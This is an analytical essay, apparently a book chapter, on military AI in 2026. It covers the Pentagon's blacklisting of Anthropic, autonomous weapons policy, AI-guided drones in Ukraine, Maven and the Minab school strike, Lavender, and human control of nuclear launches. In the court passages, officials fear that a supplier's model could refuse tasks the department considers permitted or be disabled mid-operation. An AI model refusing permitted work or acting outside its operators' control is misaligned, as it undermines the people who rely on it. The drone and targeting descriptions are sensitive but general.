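Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

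Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws that Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes the designation as the first public use of such a label against a US company.

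Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked one of them in March and ruled it unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism and had not given it a chance to respond before acting. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. On March 4, a day after the date on the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with his description of the company as hostile. She added that the department remains free to choose its suppliers.

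The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which declined in April to pause the second designation. As MeriTalk reports, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He held that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the department considers permitted.

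The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product and found none, while Katsas did not require a bad motive. Anthropic says his reading would allow a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to be used against any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

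On October 13 the company asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

OpenAI, whose models the department adopted more widely during the dispute, also says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble those it rejected from Anthropic, and the dispute would be more about who decides which uses are permitted than about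 a military need for autonomous weapons. But OpenAI is describing its own contracts, and Amodei, a competitor, called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo.

### What the rules require of people and machines

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, Trump orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

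The same document requires AI systems to have four qualities:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

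None of these definitions requires a person to approve an action in advance. A system that fires unless an officer stops it could count as controllable, and so could one whose operators correct it after a bad strike. Trump holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law. He mentions "appropriate human oversight" of autonomous technology only when he accuses competitors of neglecting it.

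The president's June memorandum requires rigorous testing and tells agencies to submit standard test methods within 120 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as a departure from earlier guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the administration pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both can be right, because a system can pass every performance test and still be used to watch people who should not be watched. The June memorandum gives the test officer some protection against the January one, since a board inside the department has no obvious power to waive a president's order.

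The main US rule on autonomous weapons is older than both documents. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. An officer might exercise judgment by choosing each target, or by choosing an area and a period in which a weapon may search for targets on its own. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the department should update its definitions.

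Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to revise the directive. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a new edition might relax the rule for nonlethal or lower-risk uses while keeping people in the loop for lethal systems.

The directive is department policy, not a statute, so Hegseth could change it without Congress. His January memo does not exclude the directive from the requirements that the Barrier Removal Board can waive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill in June to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. If the provision is enacted, the board could not waive that principle.

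### What the forces were using by late 2026

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and by September 2026 its users could choose among several companies' models, including ChatGPT and Grok. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. But the platform's task force had taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so access may vary between units.

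The department had also put commercial models into Maven, a Palantir software platform that organizes intelligence and helps analysts identify possible targets. Michael said on September 10 that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier and that about 90 percent of the whole transition was complete. In October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, Claude had still supported operations against Iran a week before the announcement. Their account is consistent with Michael's only if that work was part of the 10 percent of the transition that was still unfinished in September.

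The transition took more than seven months, although Hegseth had set a limit of six. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play". Her point also applies to the 30-day rule, because forces that receive a model within a month may still take far longer to integrate it into their work. Hegseth had anticipated this problem in January by ordering systems with parts the department can easily replace.

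Other parts of the government continue to work with Anthropic. In December the company opened its cybersecurity model to vetted US public-sector teams, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The model finds flaws and drafts repairs, but people must confirm the flaws and approve the repairs. Anthropic expects confirming flaws to become the bottleneck and advises agencies to assign more staff to it. An agency short of staff could instead be tempted to skip the check.

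Since September 8, the Pentagon has also required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security in its own software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

There is little public evidence about how well the military's AI projects work. In the survey described earlier, the Government Accountability Office asked whether teams followed the department's AI principles, not whether the seven projects work. Michael, who reported that Maven's users prefer the new models, is the official who oversaw the change.

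### The case for speed and the case against it

Department officials have a serious argument for adopting AI quickly. Commercial models improve every few months, so a two-year approval process gives soldiers tools that civilians have already abandoned. Early use also reveals faults that laboratory testing misses, and Hegseth wants operators' feedback within days. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

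Delay can also get people killed. A base that waits a year for permission to use an anti-drone system spends that year without it. In another memo, the department tells approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk and to justify every refusal in writing, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The department also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same weapon in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time without requiring anyone to accept an untested system.

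The department also has a reasonable argument against suppliers' restrictions. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know what the software will do. But a written restriction that both sides know about creates less uncertainty than a hidden one, and the department can buy another product for the excluded task.

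Critics worry most about testing. Frequent updates require frequent tests, because results for one model may not hold for its successor. Weapons that keep learning after deployment are even harder to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification is no longer certain to hold once such a weapon meets conditions that were absent from its tests, and that an enemy can create those conditions on purpose through camouflage or deception. It is reasonable to start using a document summarizer early and fix its faults later, but a weapon may already have killed the wrong people by the time a fault is found.

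### How much of this is about China

The Department of War memo does not name China. Hegseth writes that the US military must "build on its lead over our adversaries", but does not measure that lead or how fast it is shrinking. A classified annex may contain a comparison, but the public argument does not depend on China being ahead.

Figures for commercial AI also put the United States ahead. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic estimated its lead over the major Chinese developers at six to 12 months. This is one company's estimate about AI models, and it is weak evidence of how well either army uses them.

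A country in the lead can still have good reason to hurry. If US companies are nine months ahead but the Pentagon takes two years to approve a model, American forces would have worse AI than Chinese forces that adopt new models at once. This rivalry justifies faster purchasing and testing, but Hegseth gives no evidence that waiting for an officer to approve a strike loses battles.

Several of Hegseth's orders would make sense even if the United States had no rival. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents could bring the savings that any large employer wants. The ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'" is part of a domestic argument about diversity policies. Hegseth also cites a presidential order to pursue AI dominance for economic competitiveness as well as national security. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at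 the Pentagon's own university, describes military modernization and economic aims as deliberately joined. Lin concluded that officials took the measures against Anthropic to make a public example of a critic.

Rivalry explains other parts of the memo better. Ender's Foundry is meant to keep US forces ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", and Hegseth wants software updates to arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. He expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future" and names no condition under which the United States would slow down. Like the British officers who recommended the railway to Seistan, he does not discuss whether both sides might hold back.

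## Drones and targeting software in current wars

Two practical problems have already pushed armies at war to leave some decisions to AI. A drone pilot can lose contact with the drone, so that only onboard software can finish the attack. The main example is the war in Ukraine. A headquarters can also have more possible targets than its staff can examine, so officers rely on software to find and rank them. The main example is the US air campaign against Iran in 2026.

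### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The most common strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so a jammer can block both with radio noise. In 2024 The Christian Science Monitor reported that jammers, which once protected only the most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Pilots tend to lose the video in the last seconds of flight, when they need it most, because the jammer is often on or near the target.

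Terminal guidance is software that takes over a drone's steering in the final seconds before impact. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flies toward an old car on a dirt road and selects it as the target. A red flash signals that the software has locked on, and he lets go of the control stick. From then on, a small computer on the drone tracks the car in the camera image and corrects the course until impact, without needing a radio link.

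The software flies the last 500 meters, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometers per hour. The pilot still chooses the target and decides whether to attack, but may be unable to cancel the attack after that. If jamming has cut the link and a child runs up to the targeted car, nobody can call the drone off. In that case, a person is in the loop when the drone locks on, but nobody is on the loop to intervene during the final approach. Artillery crews have always accepted this limit, since a shell can be in the air for longer than 18 seconds.

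AI reportedly makes drones much more likely to hit their targets. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, and predicted a rate of about 80 percent with AI. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, put the rates at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Going from 15 to 75 percent would cut the number of drones used per hit from almost seven to 1.3. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes Bondar's figures and says that the new drones take only half an hour to learn.

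These figures do not fit together well. Bondar also says that the software makes a hit three or four times as likely, which matches her rates only if a unit's hit rate starts near 20 percent. For a unit that starts at 40 percent, within the official's range, a rise to 80 percent would only double the hits. Neither source describes a controlled trial, and units may save their better drones for easier or more important targets. But even a doubling would be enough to make units want the software. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex says that without it his team "simply could not hit" what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away.

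It is unclear how many drones have the software. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, about a million, up from 0.5 percent. According to Trench Art, short-range drones got the software on a large scale that year, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. But McAuliffe writes in the essay *Lethal algorithms* (September 2026) that reliable numbers are unavailable and that such drones reportedly make up a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. If so, Ukraine probably fell far short of its target.

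### When software chooses the target

The computer on the Lupynis also recognizes types of object, such as tanks, light armored vehicles and aircraft. If a programmer lets the drone attack any tank it finds in a given area, the pilot no longer chooses the target, even though the camera and the computer stay the same.

Russia seems to have gone furthest in handing decisions to drone software. McAuliffe reports that it fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in early 2025. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered V2Us found an Nvidia computer running AI software, and variants from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. The missing hardware is good evidence that no pilot could steer those variants, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to coordinates entered before launch. In July 2026, a Russian AI drone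 killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators picked the general area, and the software picked the point to strike.

Ukrainian claims have similar gaps. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that could select targets without contact with a pilot, though nobody mass-produces it. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who has an interest in showing that drones work, says that they found and killed people on their own in a test about two years earlier. McAuliffe also mentions reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but operators had apparently programmed them in advance, so it is doubtful that they selected their own targets.

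By late 2026, both armies had probably killed people with drones that chose the final target, but neither was doing so in large numbers. As recently as March 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

Doubts about reliability are one reason drones still have human operators. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain at least for the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometers on its own may develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He would have a person guide the drone to the right area and let it search only there. Another expert, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, says the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does.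 A tank that has burned out or been captured by the drone's own side can still match those examples.

### Did jamming force the change?

Drone pilots handed over steering for the last few hundred meters of flight because Russian jamming had already cut their control and software could still steer. They did not do it to save money or because a minister wanted an AI strategy. Each side's countermeasures also become obsolete quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months. The team then built a system that navigates by camera when every radio and satellite link is gone.

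But both armies can also counter jamming without software, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fiber. A jammer can't affect the fiber, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fiber adds weight, limits the range and can snag, drawbacks that terminal guidance doesn't have. Competition therefore forced both armies to counter jamming, but they often chose software because it was cheaper and more convenient. The short training time was another reason to choose it, since an army that loses experienced pilots gains most from a drone that beginners can use.

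Jamming is also a weaker reason to let software choose the target. A pilot who can see a tank from a kilometer away can select it before the link fails. Software has to choose only when the pilot never gets a usable picture, as on long flights behind the front. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the Lupynis, argues more broadly that if Russia uses AI to make decisions while attacking and Ukraine refuses to use it in defense, "we've lost, right?" He told NPR that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or even days.

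This argument rests entirely on rivalry. The man making it sells the drones, and in his own product a person chooses the target. The argument also fits some tasks better than others. A crew that must shoot down twenty incoming drones may have no time to approve each shot, but a pilot attacking a truck has several minutes while his drone flies there, so choosing the target a second faster gains him almost nothing.

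These accounts give some support to the earlier chapters' argument that daily combat corrects careless delegation. Units adopted terminal guidance after it began to work, and few trust drones to hunt for targets without an operator. But none of the accounts describes a commander who withdrew such software because it had failed. Armies seem to be cautious before they delegate, so they have fewer decisions to reverse later.

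### What Maven does

In an air campaign, people can communicate with their machines, but they have too much to look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites.

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that the Pentagon moved off Anthropic's models in 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The platform puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with a yellow box, and analysts confirm or correct the label. An officer who selects a target then sees which aircraft or missiles could hit it, ranked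 by factors such as flight time, distance and fuel. The officer can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

A person still approves each strike, but the software finds and ranks the options. Maven can also save a lot of labor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

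### Maven in the war with Iran

The air campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that US forces used the targeting software Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons.

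It is harder to establish how much of the pace came from the software. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), which counts US and Israeli strikes together, finds only about twice as many targets as in the opening days in Gaza in 2023, when Israel was bombing alone. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked how Maven had performed in the war.

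The pace later fell to 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes this to aircraft maintenance, crew rest, and probably the exhaustion of the original target list. New targets take time because people have to identify and validate them. If that is right, human checks still limited the campaign after its first week, despite the software.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the main account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who worked on the investigation.

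The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls separated the school from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and painted walls. A US analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a military site, and staff loaded the entry into Maven, which produced it as a recommended target for the first day.

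According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

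People were also less likely to catch the mistake. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have revealed the mistake.

None of this shows that a machine decided to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, who says people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outdated data can also lead to deadly strikes without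 AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the targeting data misidentified the building. Maven may have changed how many people handled the Minab entry long enough to doubt it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

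A related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026), a strongly critical account, says the system uses satellite images and structural data, and that its targets included residential towers, universities and banks.

The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting supports part of that reply. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, says that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". It attributes how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

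This correction moves the responsibility to commanders, but the system can still do harm. Suppose a program gives each name a score and the army treats everyone above 90 as a possible target. If a commander lowers the cutoff to 80, that one decision may make thousands more people possible targets before an analyst has looked at any of them. Analysts can remove some of the errors afterwards, but only if the army gives them enough time to check carefully.

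### Minutes per target

A simple formula gives the time available for each target:

minutes per target = reviewers × working minutes ÷ targets

The cell in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises had 20 people. If everyone in a cell that size reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they would have 14,400 minutes of review time a day between them.

| Reviewers | Targets per day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
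| 20 | 100 | 144 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,440 |

When the number of targets rises tenfold and the staff does not grow, each target gets a tenth of the time. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. For that many targets, a staff of 20 would have 14 minutes each, while a staff as large as the 2003 cell would have 24 hours each. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* claims that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If ten of the 20 reviewers are on duty at any time, they would have 36 seconds for each nomination.

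Centcom cut its specialists in civilian harm from ten to one. By the same formula, ten specialists reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have had about seven minutes for each target, and one would have had 43 seconds.

These numbers are less alarming because armies prepare many of their targets before a war begins, so reviewing the first day's list can take more than one day. If the review is spread over ten days, the 20 reviewers again have 144 minutes per target, as much as 200 reviewers would have in one day.

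The software also changes how analysts spend their time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that rate, an analyst with 144 minutes per target would spend about four of them on analysis. With ten times as many targets, the analyst would have 14.4 minutes for each, but if Maven did all the collecting, all of that time could go to analysis, about three times as much as before. With about 33 times as many targets, analysis time would fall back to about four minutes per target.

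Commanders decide whether software gives people more time to judge or just more targets. Cukor's split between collecting and judging may also undervalue the collecting. An analyst who has to fetch satellite images by hand may notice a soccer pitch that nobody asked about. At Minab, though, the warning was in a separate system, and an analyst working by hand might have missed it too.

### Who set the pace?

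The United States hit 1,000 targets in a day because the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, not because Iran forced it to. That demand left less time to finalize the targets. Planners hoped to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, which explains the size of the first strike but not the rush to prepare it. The United States chose the date, and it could have spent another week checking targets without weakening the attack, unless waiting would have lost the element of surprise.

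Speed matters more for targets that move. The crew of a missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a strike that takes an officer an hour to approve will hit an empty field. A school or a naval base doesn't move, so using the same fast process to target it gives up human judgment where the enemy's speed does not require it.

The suppliers also have an interest in this pace. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says that a system that cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Demand from inside the military rose after the software became available. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that his biggest fear was "really not the adversary at this point" but whether the department could supply enough computing power for its own users.

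In Gaza, too, the pressure came largely from above. One of the officers who spoke to +972 said superiors kept demanding more targets. Hamas fighters hid among civilians, which made targets hard to find, but nothing they did required the army to find a certain number each day.

### Do people correct the machine?

Having minutes to review a target helps only if people use that time to disagree with the software when they should. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which part of the plane was hidden. In most rounds they then received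 a recommendation and could change their answer.

The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well in practice also switched less often.

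The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. In May 2025 Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and looked at errors directly. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. Using a model, they estimated that cadets had an 8 percent chance of following wrong AI advice that they could have checked against the picture, compared with 18 percent for the others. The researchers think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they cannot prove it.

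They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials and the others in 45 percent, which would make distrust of the AI a much bigger problem than trust. But these figures may be misleading. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of every nine, there would be about 524 rounds with advice in total, and the study counts 516 trials. The trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so a cadet who was right from the start would count as having rejected good advice.

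Distrust of automated systems can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under stress.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants in simulations identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both experiments. They were less willing to change their minds after judging someone a civilian than after judging someone an enemy, so they resisted bad advice to kill more than bad advice to spare.

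All these participants made up their own minds before they saw the system's advice. A Maven user often sees the yellow box first and may never form an independent opinion. The West Point experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice. It could not test whether they fail to act when a system gives no warning. Officials say staff at Minab made this mistake by waiting for a warning that the system never gave.

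### What happened after the failures

Automated weapons had failed in earlier wars. In 2003, errors in the US Patriot air-defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the units' practice of leaving the system on its automated settings had made the accidents more likely. A soldier who doubts such a system can do little to prevent accidents if the standard procedure is to let it run.

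The known response to Minab was to add software. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had built new functions into Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for facts that would rule out a target. These functions have reportedly caught some errors. The officials described no decision to slow the process, cut the number of targets per reviewer or restore the civilian-harm teams.

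More software may well save lives, because a program can compare thousands of old entries with recent images, which a staff of 20 could not do. But studies cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* find that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Centcom's staff trusted Maven to catch outdated entries even before Palantir added a function to do so, and they have more reason to trust it now.

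## Nuclear launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of launch decisions, and no government admits to having handed them to AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition forces governments to delegate, because if time pressure leads governments to delegate any decision, it should lead them to delegate this one. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner. The rivalry is also intense. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes how the United States, China and Russia want to upgrade their arsenals, partly with weapons for regional wars.

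### From warning to launch

In the United States, satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines would give the first warning of an attack, and radars would then track the missiles. Officers would judge whether the attack was real and call an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would brief the president on the options. The president would choose one, without needing anyone else's agreement, and prove his identity with a code. Crews would then check the order and launch the weapons. According to Wellerstein (2020), practically every nuclear-armed state leaves this choice to a single leader.

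| Stage | What people do | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers judge whether the sensors show a real attack | Software that helps to detect launches |
| Assessment | Staff work out who fired and at what | Analysis of intelligence and reconnaissance |
| Advice | The head of Strategic Command explains the options | Models of how a conflict might unfold; possibly language models that compare options |
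| Order | The president decides | None that any government admits |
| Execution | Crews check the order and launch | Help with targeting and with protecting networks from hackers |

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes AI as improving warning and targeting while speeding up decisions. Most of this work is secret, so it is unclear how much is already in service.

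The president can receive less advice than the official procedure suggests. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that in exercises and real incidents, some involving North Korea, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

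The Soviet Union probably came closest to automating a launch. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles could reach Moscow within minutes and kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Soviet engineers therefore built Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a precedent for automating launch decisions. But according to the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed former Soviet officers for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), people still made the final decision.

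By his account, Perimeter worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shocks in the ground and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military command still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
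5. If those officers decided to act, they fired command rockets, which flew across the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Machines confirmed the attack, passed on launch authority and carried the order. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it, but the officers in the bunker would have had almost no way to check the sensor data. If they had followed their instructions, they would have approved the system's result, whatever it was.

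Perimeter also reduced the pressure to decide quickly whether to launch. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, since retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it probably served more to reassure Soviet leaders than to frighten Washington.

The United States and Britain also feared losing their leaders in an attack, but they prepared for it without using sensors to transfer launch authority. The US Navy flies E-6 Mercury aircraft to keep the president connected to the nuclear forces after an attack (Arms Control Today, 2018). British prime ministers write letters by hand that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Rivalry forced all three states to prepare for the death of their leaders, but only the Soviet Union is known to have automated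 part of its response.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the public commitments on human control over nuclear weapons use up to July 2026, which differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Who | When | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
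| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
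| Russia | 2026 | human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |

Pakistan has also said that it supports human control over these decisions.

Suppose software concludes that an attack is under way and recommends one response, which the president approves two minutes later. This would satisfy Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, because a person made the decision, but it might break the August 2022 promise, which also covers the actions that inform the decision.

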